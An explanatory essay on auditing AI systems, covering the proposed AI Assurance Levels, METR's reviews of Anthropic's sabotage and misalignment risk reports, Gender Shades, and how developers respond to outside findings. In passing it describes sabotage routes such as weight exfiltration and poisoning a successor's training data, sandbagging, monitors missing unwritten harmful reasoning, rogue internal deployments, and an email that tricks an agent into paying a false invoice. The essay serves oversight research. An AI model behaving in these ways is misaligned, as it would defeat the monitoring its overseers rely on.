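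Better criteria are starting to appear. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors. Under these guidelines, a user's own statement of age is no longer sufficient by itself, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. The guidelines are not binding, but Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that most companies now compare their own measures with them. Their article covers the third round of risk reports, some of which were still unpublished on 1 December 2026.

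In that round Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and drive people to less safe alternatives. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and found the company non-compliant on protecting minors. FTI had reached the same conclusion a year earlier, when the guidelines were too new to be the main benchmark, so the finding was not due to the guidelines alone. But an auditor less willing than FTI to confront a client can now cite a published text when the client disagrees.

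## Auditing a frontier developer's safety claims

An auditor of a frontier developer has few published guidelines to cite against its client, whereas Pornhub's auditor could cite one. The developer typically claims that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and experts disagree about how much evidence such a claim needs. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which would let readers see how much checking an auditor did before reaching a conclusion. METR's reviews of Anthropic are good examples of the checking done so far.

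### The four AI Assurance Levels

An assurance level describes how confident the auditor is, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | Access | Rough cost | Ready (January 2026 forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | a few weeks to a few months | queries to several versions of a model, and some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | already |
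| AAL-2, moderate | months at least | grey-box access, safety documents, decision records and staff in several departments | $1 million or more | early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | several years | white-box access to all models, and any record, process or relevant employee | several million dollars a year | possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | continuous | the same, plus tamper-evident logs, the hardware itself and short-notice inspections | several million dollars a year | possibly late 2027 |

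Suppose a developer claims that none of its models can break into a company's network without human help. At AAL-1, a small team might spend three weeks running its own hacking tests on the latest model. The team could switch off the filters and see the model's written reasoning and the probabilities behind its answers. Brundage and colleagues call this black-box access, though Casper and colleagues would count the probabilities as grey-box. The team would also read the documents it received and interview a few key employees.

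Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for each level. The one for AAL-1 is that, in three weeks, the auditor found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Such an audit can catch a model that writes working attack code in standard tests, or a policy that plainly contradicts the company's own documents. It would miss a skill that appears only under elaborate elicitation, or a second model that nobody had mentioned.

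At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It reruns some of the developer's hacking tests, attacks the model for longer and looks for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. It also checks that customers get the same model and asks employees whether they followed the release checklist. In the sample conclusion, the auditor says it reproduced the developer's tests and confirmed that the developer had followed its release procedure. An AAL-2 audit can expose sloppy work and hand-picked results, but a developer determined to hide a training run would probably succeed.

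An AAL-3 auditor follows major decisions as the developer makes them, and uses compute accounting to look for hidden models. If the developer's chips could have done 100 units of work in a month and its records explain only 80, the auditor asks about the other 20. If those are explained too, the auditor could conclude that there were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. This should reveal most concealment, although a developer could still cheat by tampering with the monitoring software or the chips. Someone other than the developer has to pay for the audit, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself.

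For AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues borrow from arms control and assume that the developer is trying to cheat. Several independent teams would inspect its buildings at short notice, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They could confirm, for instance, that the developer had obeyed an agreed ban on training models for dangerous tasks. They should find even fairly small hidden training runs, but could miss a method of evasion that no expert had thought of. Governments might need this level to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

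Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. When they wrote, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. If their cost estimates, which they describe as highly uncertain, are roughly right, an AAL-2 audit would cost about as much as Illinois's maximum fine for a first failure to get an audit. Large developers could easily afford that, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for them.

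### The proposal's authors and critics

The paper's authors include people from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AVERI, which all evaluate or audit AI, and from the insurance company AIUC and the testing firm UL Solutions. These organisations know the practical problems well, but they could also get more work if developers adopted the levels. Three authors worked for METR, and the paper counts one of METR's reviews among the first AAL-1 audits. According to a note on the first page, authorship doesn't mean agreement with every claim or endorsement by anyone's employer.

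The levels have attracted little published criticism; critics have mostly attacked the auditors. Gyges questions METR's independence and authority, and argues that it has too few staff to check Anthropic. If that is right, giving METR more time and better access won't make it a reliable check. Brundage and colleagues anticipate the concern about independence by demanding cooling-off periods and more varied income at AAL-2, and outside payment at AAL-3. But they accept lighter rules for AAL-1, the only level they thought auditors could already reach.

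Cotra's doubt about methods is harder to answer, because without a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, even an auditor with access to every file and weight could be unable to tell. The higher levels mainly protect readers against a dishonest company. Brundage and colleagues accept that even an AAL-3 auditor could miss unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques, and inspecting buildings and chips at AAL-4 seems unlikely to fix that. A reader who takes "very high assurance" to mean that the model is very probably safe could be badly misled.

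A single number also combines several things that may vary separately. An audit might have excellent access to documents but hardly any testing, and an auditor whom the company can dismiss. For this reason, METR's reviews of Anthropic don't fit neatly into any one level.

### The 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) as practice for obligations that its safety policy might later impose. The report concluded that the risk of the company's models committing sabotage was very low but not fully negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might copy its own weights to an outside computer or poison its successor's training data.

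METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the argument claim by claim. Anthropic had listed nine ways in which sabotage could happen and given reasons to think each unlikely. It also made three general claims about Claude Opus 4, its main model at the time:

- The model was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially ones that required more than tens of minutes of independent work.
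- It couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during complex tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

METR received the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review of it, and sample data from earlier alignment tests. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its judgement would depend on, and asked the company to confirm them. It then asked follow-up questions in writing and in interviews, for instance about a "deceptive AI persona" that had appeared in early versions of the model, and about whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR mostly had to take Anthropic's word for the answers. It ran no new tests for the review, though it had measured the models' abilities before.

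Anthropic removed some details from the public version, mainly about how it trained its models and filtered their data. METR compared the two versions and found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified on balance. But it asked Anthropic to summarise the withheld evidence on how far Opus 4 differed from earlier models, and the company added a description.

METR agreed that the risk was low. It accepted Anthropic's reasoning on all nine routes to sabotage and on the model's unreliability, but only "mostly" agreed with the other two general claims. Its main objection was that a model might not need to write down a simple harmful thought. A model reviewing a colleague's code could approve a dangerous line without writing out why, and someone reading its written reasoning would see nothing odd. METR considered this unlikely for Opus 4, and the objection only slightly reduced its confidence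 in the overall conclusion.

METR's review also improved the report before publication. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version lists 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new.

Brundage and colleagues class this work as AAL-1. That level roughly matches how far METR relied on the company's statements, but METR saw more internal material than an AAL-1 auditor needs and did less testing. METR also acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

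### How METR agreed that risk was low but rejected the argument

Anthropic continued to send its reports to METR. It answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered the newer Claude Opus 4.6. In May METR (2026) judged that another Anthropic report, on the danger of models automating AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the report relied heavily on evidence the public couldn't see, including a staff survey and internal tests. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. After both reviews, METR expected Anthropic to revise the published text.

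In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report covering February to July. According to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claimed that its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent most possible catastrophes.

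Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company and kept its conclusions.

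Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk.

Suppose an engineer calls a footbridge safe because inspectors have checked every bolt. A reviewer finds that they checked only some of the bolts and kept poor notes, but also that nothing heavier than a bicycle ever crosses. The reviewer can agree that the bridge is unlikely to collapse without accepting the engineer's reason. The difference matters if someone wants to drive a lorry across, because the reviewer's conclusion depends on the traffic staying light.

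Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A model that can't carry out a long plan unnoticed is unlikely to do enormous damage, whatever its aims. But developers are working hard to make models more capable, so this reason gets weaker with each release. Anthropic listed some of the same problems among its report's limitations, including that its models might have stronger covert abilities, or recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believed.

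The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had redacted from the public version. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so people who read only the public version would probably have been too optimistic about it.

This review included no interviews or testing, so it falls short of AAL-1, but it was more critical than the deeper review a year earlier. A reviewer can often find a gap in an argument by reading it carefully. To confirm that a model is safe, the reviewer would also need to check whether the evidence is true.

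### The assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR had much better access for its November assessment of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If models do more of the work of building their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

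Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over that period, or roughly half a year's work for one person, which lends some support to Gyges's complaint about staffing.

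METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval understates the uncertainty, because the estimate also depended on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less finely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

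METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It stressed that this estimate was highly uncertain and that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omitted the limit to well-specified tasks when it summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago".

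Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose this, and published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts, who can't see that evidence, might have interpreted it differently.

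METR's access revealed something that outsiders could not have found. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public statement with the private version of the report. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From the figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. Anthropic's public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was accurate for that figure, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

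The numbers also affected whether Anthropic's models had passed the early-warning threshold in its safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, again agreed with the conclusion that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but questioned an important part of the case. METR thought it plausible that those models had already passed the threshold.

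An outside review can also help by making a company go through its own records. Anthropic came across the fourth of its hacking incidents, which its own scan had missed, while collecting transcripts to share with METR.

The November assessment falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. It lasted long enough for AAL-2 and used interviews and internal data, but METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. It also addressed only one question, while an AAL-2 audit would cover the company's safety practices more broadly.

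### What other developers have allowed

METR has also carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The published work gives outsiders different amounts of insight into each developer:

| Developer | Examples of outside review |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR's reviews of its risk reports; the eleven-week assessment; a three-week attack on its systems for monitoring AI agents |
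| OpenAI | METR's evaluations of GPT-5 and, before release, GPT-5.6 Sol; an attack on its agent monitoring; a brief investigation of a hacking incident; an outside review of safety work for its open model gpt-oss |
| Google and Meta | a joint pilot with Anthropic and OpenAI on AI agents used inside the companies |
| Amazon | a pilot risk assessment |

The joint pilot is the best basis for a comparison because METR studied the same risk at four companies over the same month. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of "rogue deployments", in which AI agents inside a company run without its knowledge or permission. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The contrast with the November assessment may be due more to the subject than to the companies' attitudes, because details of how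 a developer speeds up its research are far more useful to its rivals than details of how it monitors its agents.

Attacking a developer's monitoring is narrower in scope, but it can produce firmer evidence than reading a report about it. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI has allowed a similar exercise. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have also tested unreleased models, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed some of the problems they found before release. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. A rival has the skill to find faults and little reason to hide them, but it has a commercial interest in the result.

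Anthropic has opened its written safety arguments to more outside criticism than the other developers in the table, so it has also received more published complaints. METR's objections to Anthropic's reports are not evidence that other developers have better arguments. Some companies, including xAI and the Chinese developers, are not on METR's list of partners, though other evaluators may have examined their models.

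### Whether AAL-2 arrived on time

Brundage and colleagues forecast that an AAL-2 audit would be feasible by early to mid-2026 if the field invested in protecting companies' secrets and standardising its methods. The forecast could be right even if no company agreed to such an audit, but without an example it is hard to tell whether the methods would work together.

No published review appears to have met all of AAL-2's main conditions by December. To meet them, an auditor would have had to rerun a sample of the developer's tests, confirm that customers were getting the audited model and check how the company made its safety decisions. AAL-2 also calls for accredited auditors, but nobody yet accredits auditors of frontier developers. The nearest attempt before the middle of the year was the four-company pilot, but it covered only one month and one kind of risk. The assessment at Anthropic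 came closer to the requirements for time and access, but it finished in late October.

Some parts of such an audit now exist separately. METR has shown that a developer will let outsiders work inside it for months, and Google and AVERI have tested a secure enclave in which both sides kept real secrets. The forecast was therefore a little too optimistic, mostly about how soon anyone would combine these parts in one audit.

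AAL-3 now looks unlikely in early 2027, despite the suggestion that it might be possible then. METR's place inside Anthropic could provide the years of continuous access that AAL-3 requires, and METR already works there unpaid by the company. But an AAL-3 auditor would also have the authority to examine any system or decision, and its full report would go to an outside body, which does not yet exist. Anthropic still decides which evidence METR may publish.

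## Reporting the findings and following them up

Anthropic's control over what METR may publish matters because most people know an audit only through its report. A patient at the hospital with the triage assistant can't repeat the tests or question the supplier. If the report doesn't mention that the supplier withheld its logs, the patient will probably assume the auditor read them.

### What a report should contain

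Brundage and colleagues propose a standard layout for reports on frontier developers. It covers the scope and any exclusions, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the auditor's reservations, the reasoning, and recommendations for fixing faults. Another auditor with the same access should be able to repeat the main steps and reach a similar result. The layout would suit smaller audits too. For the triage assistant, the auditor could record the following:

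| Part of the report | What the auditor writes down |
|---|---|
| Scope | the software version, the dates and whatever the audit left out |
| Criteria | the pass mark, who chose it and when |
| Access | what the auditor asked for, received and was refused |
| Methods | how many visits, how the auditor chose them and who judged the ratings |
| Findings | all the results, including those that didn't fit the overall conclusion |
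| Confidence | the margin of error and the level of assurance |
| Expiry | the changes that cancel the conclusion, and a final date |

Suppose the auditor ends the report with this sentence: "We tested the triage assistant extensively and found it safe and reliable for emergency use." A reader can't tell how many tests that means, what counted as safe, or whether the sentence still applies after the next update. With the same (invented) evidence, a sound conclusion might read:

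> We could not establish whether the assistant meets the hospital's limit of rating no more than 5% of patients as less urgent than senior nurses would. In 400 past visits chosen at random, it did so for 18 patients (4.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 7%). Eight of these errors occurred because the software cuts notes off after 2,000 characters. The supplier refused to show us its logs, so we do not know whether it uses the same model on busy evenings. Only two of the patients were women having heart attacks, so we draw no conclusion about that group. Our findings apply to version 4.2 of the software. They lapse after twelve months, or sooner if the hospital changes the software or the supplier changes the model.

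The hospital would probably rather announce that the rate is below 5% than use this version. The rate was 4.5% in the 400 visits, but the assistant's overall rate may not be below 5%.

Brundage and colleagues propose letting a company correct factual errors in a draft and recording its other objections with the auditor's answers. For example, the auditor should change the figures if the hospital shows that one patient was counted twice, but should refuse a request just to restore the word "reliable" and publish that request. Brundage and colleagues also note that financial audits improved when the lead auditor had to sign the findings.

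Some narrower reporting standards already exist. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses one called STREAM to compare what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote about their tests for chemical and biological risks. A shared list of items lets readers notice what a developer has omitted.

### Full and shortened versions

Brundage and colleagues propose that the company's board, the relevant executives and sometimes regulators receive the full report. Other employees and government bodies might get a lightly redacted version. The company could publish a summary, with the auditor's statement that it is fair. Sending the full report to the board matters because otherwise the managers responsible for a fault might be the only people who read about it.

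People who can reduce the harm also need the relevant findings quickly. The triage nurses could put the most urgent symptoms at the top of their notes from the day they learn about the 2,000-character limit. Patients have less use for the software details, but they should be able to read the conclusion and its limits.

Some redactions are reasonable. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, in a piece that UK AISI summarises, argues for publishing an evaluation's purpose and methods while withholding sensitive material, such as datasets on weapons or cyberattacks and details of successful jailbreaks. An auditor of the office agent could withhold the wording of an email that tricks the agent into paying a false invoice, but still report that it worked in 12 of 300 attempts.

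An auditor can limit redaction by agreeing on the permitted reasons before the work starts, when nobody knows which findings will be embarrassing. The published version should mark each gap and give the reason for it. The auditor should also tell readers whether the conclusion depends on the missing evidence, as METR did after Anthropic's redactions. Brundage and colleagues want arbitrators to settle disagreements, and eventually a standard-setting body. That body would have to be independent of the developers to be of much use.

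An evaluator can also publish its findings separately from the developer, so that the developer's own summary is not the only public account. SecureBio did this for a pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and plans to do so again when it considers this necessary and helpful.

### When the company refuses access

*AS 3105*, a standard from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), covers financial audits in which the client, poor records or a lack of time prevented part of the work. The auditor may have to qualify the opinion, which means giving one with a stated exception, or disclaim it, which means giving none. The choice depends on how important the missing work was, and the report must explain why the opinion was qualified or disclaimed.

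At the hospital, the auditor who couldn't see the supplier's logs could give a qualified opinion that excludes busy evenings. If the supplier had also stopped the auditor from replaying old visits, the auditor would have had almost no evidence about the ratings and should have disclaimed an opinion.

Brundage and colleagues go further and want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, treating a refusal of access as evidence against the company if it gives no adequate reason. They cite *AS 3105* as a precedent, but its rule on restricted scope only requires the auditor to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. A good argument for the stricter approach is that a company expecting a bad finding might happily accept no finding instead.

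It can be unfair to assume that evidence an auditee withholds would count against it. A hospital may not control its supplier's logs, and a company may be legally unable to share some personal data. An auditor should first ask for the reason and offer a safer arrangement, such as reading the files on the company's premises. An adverse inference seems justified if the auditee holds the evidence and also refuses the safer arrangement. Either way, the report should state what the auditor asked for, who refused and what reason they gave.

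### How long a finding holds

An audit finding can become out of date the day after publication, if the supplier replaces the model that night. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the frequency of checks to how fast things change:

| What may change | Type of check | For the triage assistant |
|---|---|---|
| management, safety culture, security | a thorough review once or twice a year | do nurses still have time to question a rating? |
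| models, releases, incidents | a review after each event | does a new model make different mistakes? |
| daily behaviour, settings, users' habits | continuous automatic monitoring | did last night's ratings look unusual? |

METR already combines the two slower kinds of check. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR carried out risk assessments in February to March and August to October 2026, and it also evaluates individual models such as Claude Opus 5.5. When it published its *Frontier Risk Report* on the first of those periods, METR expected that rogue deployments could become substantially harder to stop within months, so a reader relying on the report a year later would be using findings that METR had expected to go out of date.

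It is harder to decide which changes should invalidate a finding. Accountants have working thresholds for what counts as a material error, but Brundage and colleagues report no consensus on how much a model must change before it needs a new audit. Auditors could not keep up if every corrected typo required one, but requiring one only for a new model could let a dangerous change to an existing model's instructions go unaudited.

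Monitoring requires a similar compromise, between false alarms and missed changes. Suppose the hospital replays 200 stored notes every night, and chance alone makes about 3% of the ratings differ from the audited ones. If the software raises an alert at 14 or more differences, it will give a false alarm about once a year. If a change to the model makes 10% of the ratings differ, the software has about a 94% chance of catching it on the first night. A lower threshold would catch smaller changes, but staff who get a false alarm every week may start ignoring the alerts. Replaying stored notes also can't detect a fault that only new kinds of patients would trigger.

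### Checking the repairs

A recommendation is more likely to lead to a repair if it says who should act and by when. "Improve the handling of notes" could sit on a list for years, whereas "the software team removes the 2,000-character limit by 15 March" can be checked on that date. Kim and colleagues' audit method includes a table showing who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, which the auditor could use to find an owner for each fault. The nurses' habit of accepting ratings at night would be the hardest to assign, because staffing, training and screen design may all contribute.

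The auditor should then test the repair. If removing the limit corrected the eight errors it caused and changed nothing else, the assistant would have underrated 10 of the 400 patients, or 2.5%. The confidence interval would run from about 1% to 4.5%, which is within the range the hospital allows. But the auditor should confirm this with new visits, because the software team may have adjusted the program until it got those particular 400 right.

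A company's own retest can be misleading even if its figures are accurate. After a public audit of its face-analysis software, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while outside researchers measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%, and the researchers had counted every answer.

### The 2018 face-recognition audit and its follow-up

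The *Gender Shades* audit is still one of the best-documented cases of companies fixing a fault after outsiders published it. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. Existing collections of test photographs contained mostly lighter-skinned people (79.6% in one and 86.2% in another), so the researchers assembled a more balanced set from pictures of members of parliament. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) reported error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, where random guessing would give 50%, and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

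The auditors sent their results to IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese maker of Face++, in December 2017 without identifying the other companies. They published the names in February 2018. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test that August and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. *Actionable Auditing* (2019) describes the result. These are the error rates for darker-skinned women (WGBH News' *addressing gender and racial bias in facial recognition technology* (2018) also gives the 2017 figures by company):

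| Company | Named in the first audit | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | no | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | no | not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Their programs also became more accurate overall, so the companies did not have to make them worse for other people. The auditors kept the test photographs private until after the retest, so it is unlikely that the companies had trained their programs on them.

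The audit probably led to much of the improvement, since IBM and Microsoft both mentioned it when they announced their updates. But the comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence of this than it looks. Nobody had tested those two in 2017, so they might have improved just as much from a worse start. The companies also weren't randomly assigned to be named or left out.

The repairs were narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) later tested Amazon's and Microsoft's systems on several face-analysis tasks. Both companies had their smallest gaps between groups in guessing gender, the task for which researchers had publicly criticised them. In 2019 the American standards institute NIST studied 189 face-recognition algorithms and found that some wrongly matched pairs of Asian or African-American people up to 100 times as often as pairs of white people. A program that correctly classifies a Black woman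 as a woman may still confuse her with somebody else, which is the more serious error if the police are using it.

One repair created a new problem. To make its training data more varied, IBM built a collection of faces from Flickr photographs of people who had not agreed to appear in a face-recognition dataset. In June 2020, during protests over racism and policing, IBM left the face-recognition market, while Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. The audit had given campaigners evidence, but it does not deserve sole credit for those decisions.

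### How developers respond to tests of frontier models

The evidence about frontier developers is less encouraging. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, examined what happened after outsiders reported problems with these developers' models. Its lead author, Stephen Casper, also led the paper on the limits of black-box access.

Casper, Singh and colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse, meaning they were based on tests, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might reveal a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. They then looked for a public response to the 179 findings that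 met their criteria for significant risk.

For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no response that was both specific and proportionate to the risk. A response counted only if the company had publicly described a particular remedy, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Governments did little more. Of the 211 adverse findings, 40 had influenced policy in some documented way, and only one had led to binding action.

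Companies may have acted on some of the findings in the 86%, because a developer that quietly fixed a fault before release, or announced "improved safeguards" without crediting anyone, would count as not having responded. Since developers did fix some of the problems that government testers found, the true share of repairs is probably higher than 14%, but outsiders can't tell how much higher. An evaluator who doesn't know whether a fault still exists has to test for it again, and customers can't know which warnings still apply.

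The study also compares AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It recommends formal rules for how companies respond to findings, fix faults and let someone verify the fixes. The recommendation is sensible, but comparing institutions can't show how many more faults developers would fix under such rules.

The difference from *Gender Shades* may have several causes. Buolamwini and Gebru scored three competitors on the same test, any customer could understand the scores, and the companies could improve them with better data. Many findings about frontier models concern one developer, come from a test that nobody else has run, and describe a weakness that researchers don't know how to remove. The two studies also measured different things. Raji and Buolamwini retested the products, while the Belfer researchers looked for public statements.

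### Which audits have had consequences

Birhane and colleagues judged that journalists had the most impact of all the kinds of auditor they compared. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup helped bring about a settlement with the US Department of Justice that required Facebook to stop using a special audience tool for housing adverts. Campaigners often succeeded in court. In Idaho, for instance, where an algorithm had determined cuts to disabled people's benefits, the American Civil Liberties Union won an order stopping the cuts.

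Regulators can impose penalties themselves. Britain's Information Commissioner, who grades the organisations it audits from "high" to "very limited" assurance, fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. Consultancies' audits had less visible effects, partly because their clients kept the reports private.

According to Birhane and colleagues, an audit is more likely to have an effect if it names its target and makes specific demands. They thought the choice of target, the purpose and how the results were communicated mattered more than the details of measurement. Many academic audits stop at the measurement. The word "bias" appeared in about a third of the abstracts of academic audits of products, models and algorithms, but "accountability" appeared in only 14%.

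This advice is useful, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. Outside academia, Birhane and colleagues looked mostly at well-known organisations, including two news outlets and six campaign groups, and these tend to be the ones that have had successes. A small local newspaper whose investigation changed nothing would not appear. It is also hard to know who caused a change. Birhane and colleagues credit the legal group Foxglove with the reversal of an algorithm that set British school-leavers' exam grades in 2020, but thousands of students were protesting against it at the same time.

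### Whether weak audits give false credibility

Critics of auditing worry that a poor audit is worse than none, because people may trust a system they would otherwise have distrusted. Kun calls it "audit-washing" when an organisation deliberately exploits that trust. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than people.

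There is some evidence for each of these warnings. The face-recognition companies did best on the task that auditors had tested, but serious errors remained in other tasks. New York's hiring law leaves out age and disability, and the Center for Democracy and Technology thinks it is too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. HireVue's audit is the clearest example of one that served the company. The company later stopped analysing applicants' faces, but Birhane and colleagues note that it announced changes only after a privacy group complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

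The newest version of the charge concerns AEF-1, the voluntary standard for evaluators of frontier models. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard makes evaluators look independent when the industry has captured them. For example, its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, so an evaluator could meet the standard while hoping to start work next month at the company being evaluated. This is a strong objection to the standard's wording, which a revision could largely fix, but it isn't evidence that any particular evaluation reached the wrong conclusion.

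The evidence that audits prompt repairs comes mostly from a different kind of audit than the one these critics describe, so it doesn't refute them. Buolamwini and Gebru chose which products to test, had no client to please and published their results, and other researchers could retest the products. HireVue controlled what its auditor examined and who could read the report. An audit like HireVue's can still help a company find faults, but outsiders have little reason to trust the company's account of it.

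None of these studies measured how many people a weak audit misled, so we can't weigh that harm against the benefit of the repairs. Reducing the risk is easier than measuring it. If the hospital had to publish the auditor's whole conclusion wherever it advertised the audit, patients told that the triage assistant had been "independently audited" would also be told that it might have failed.
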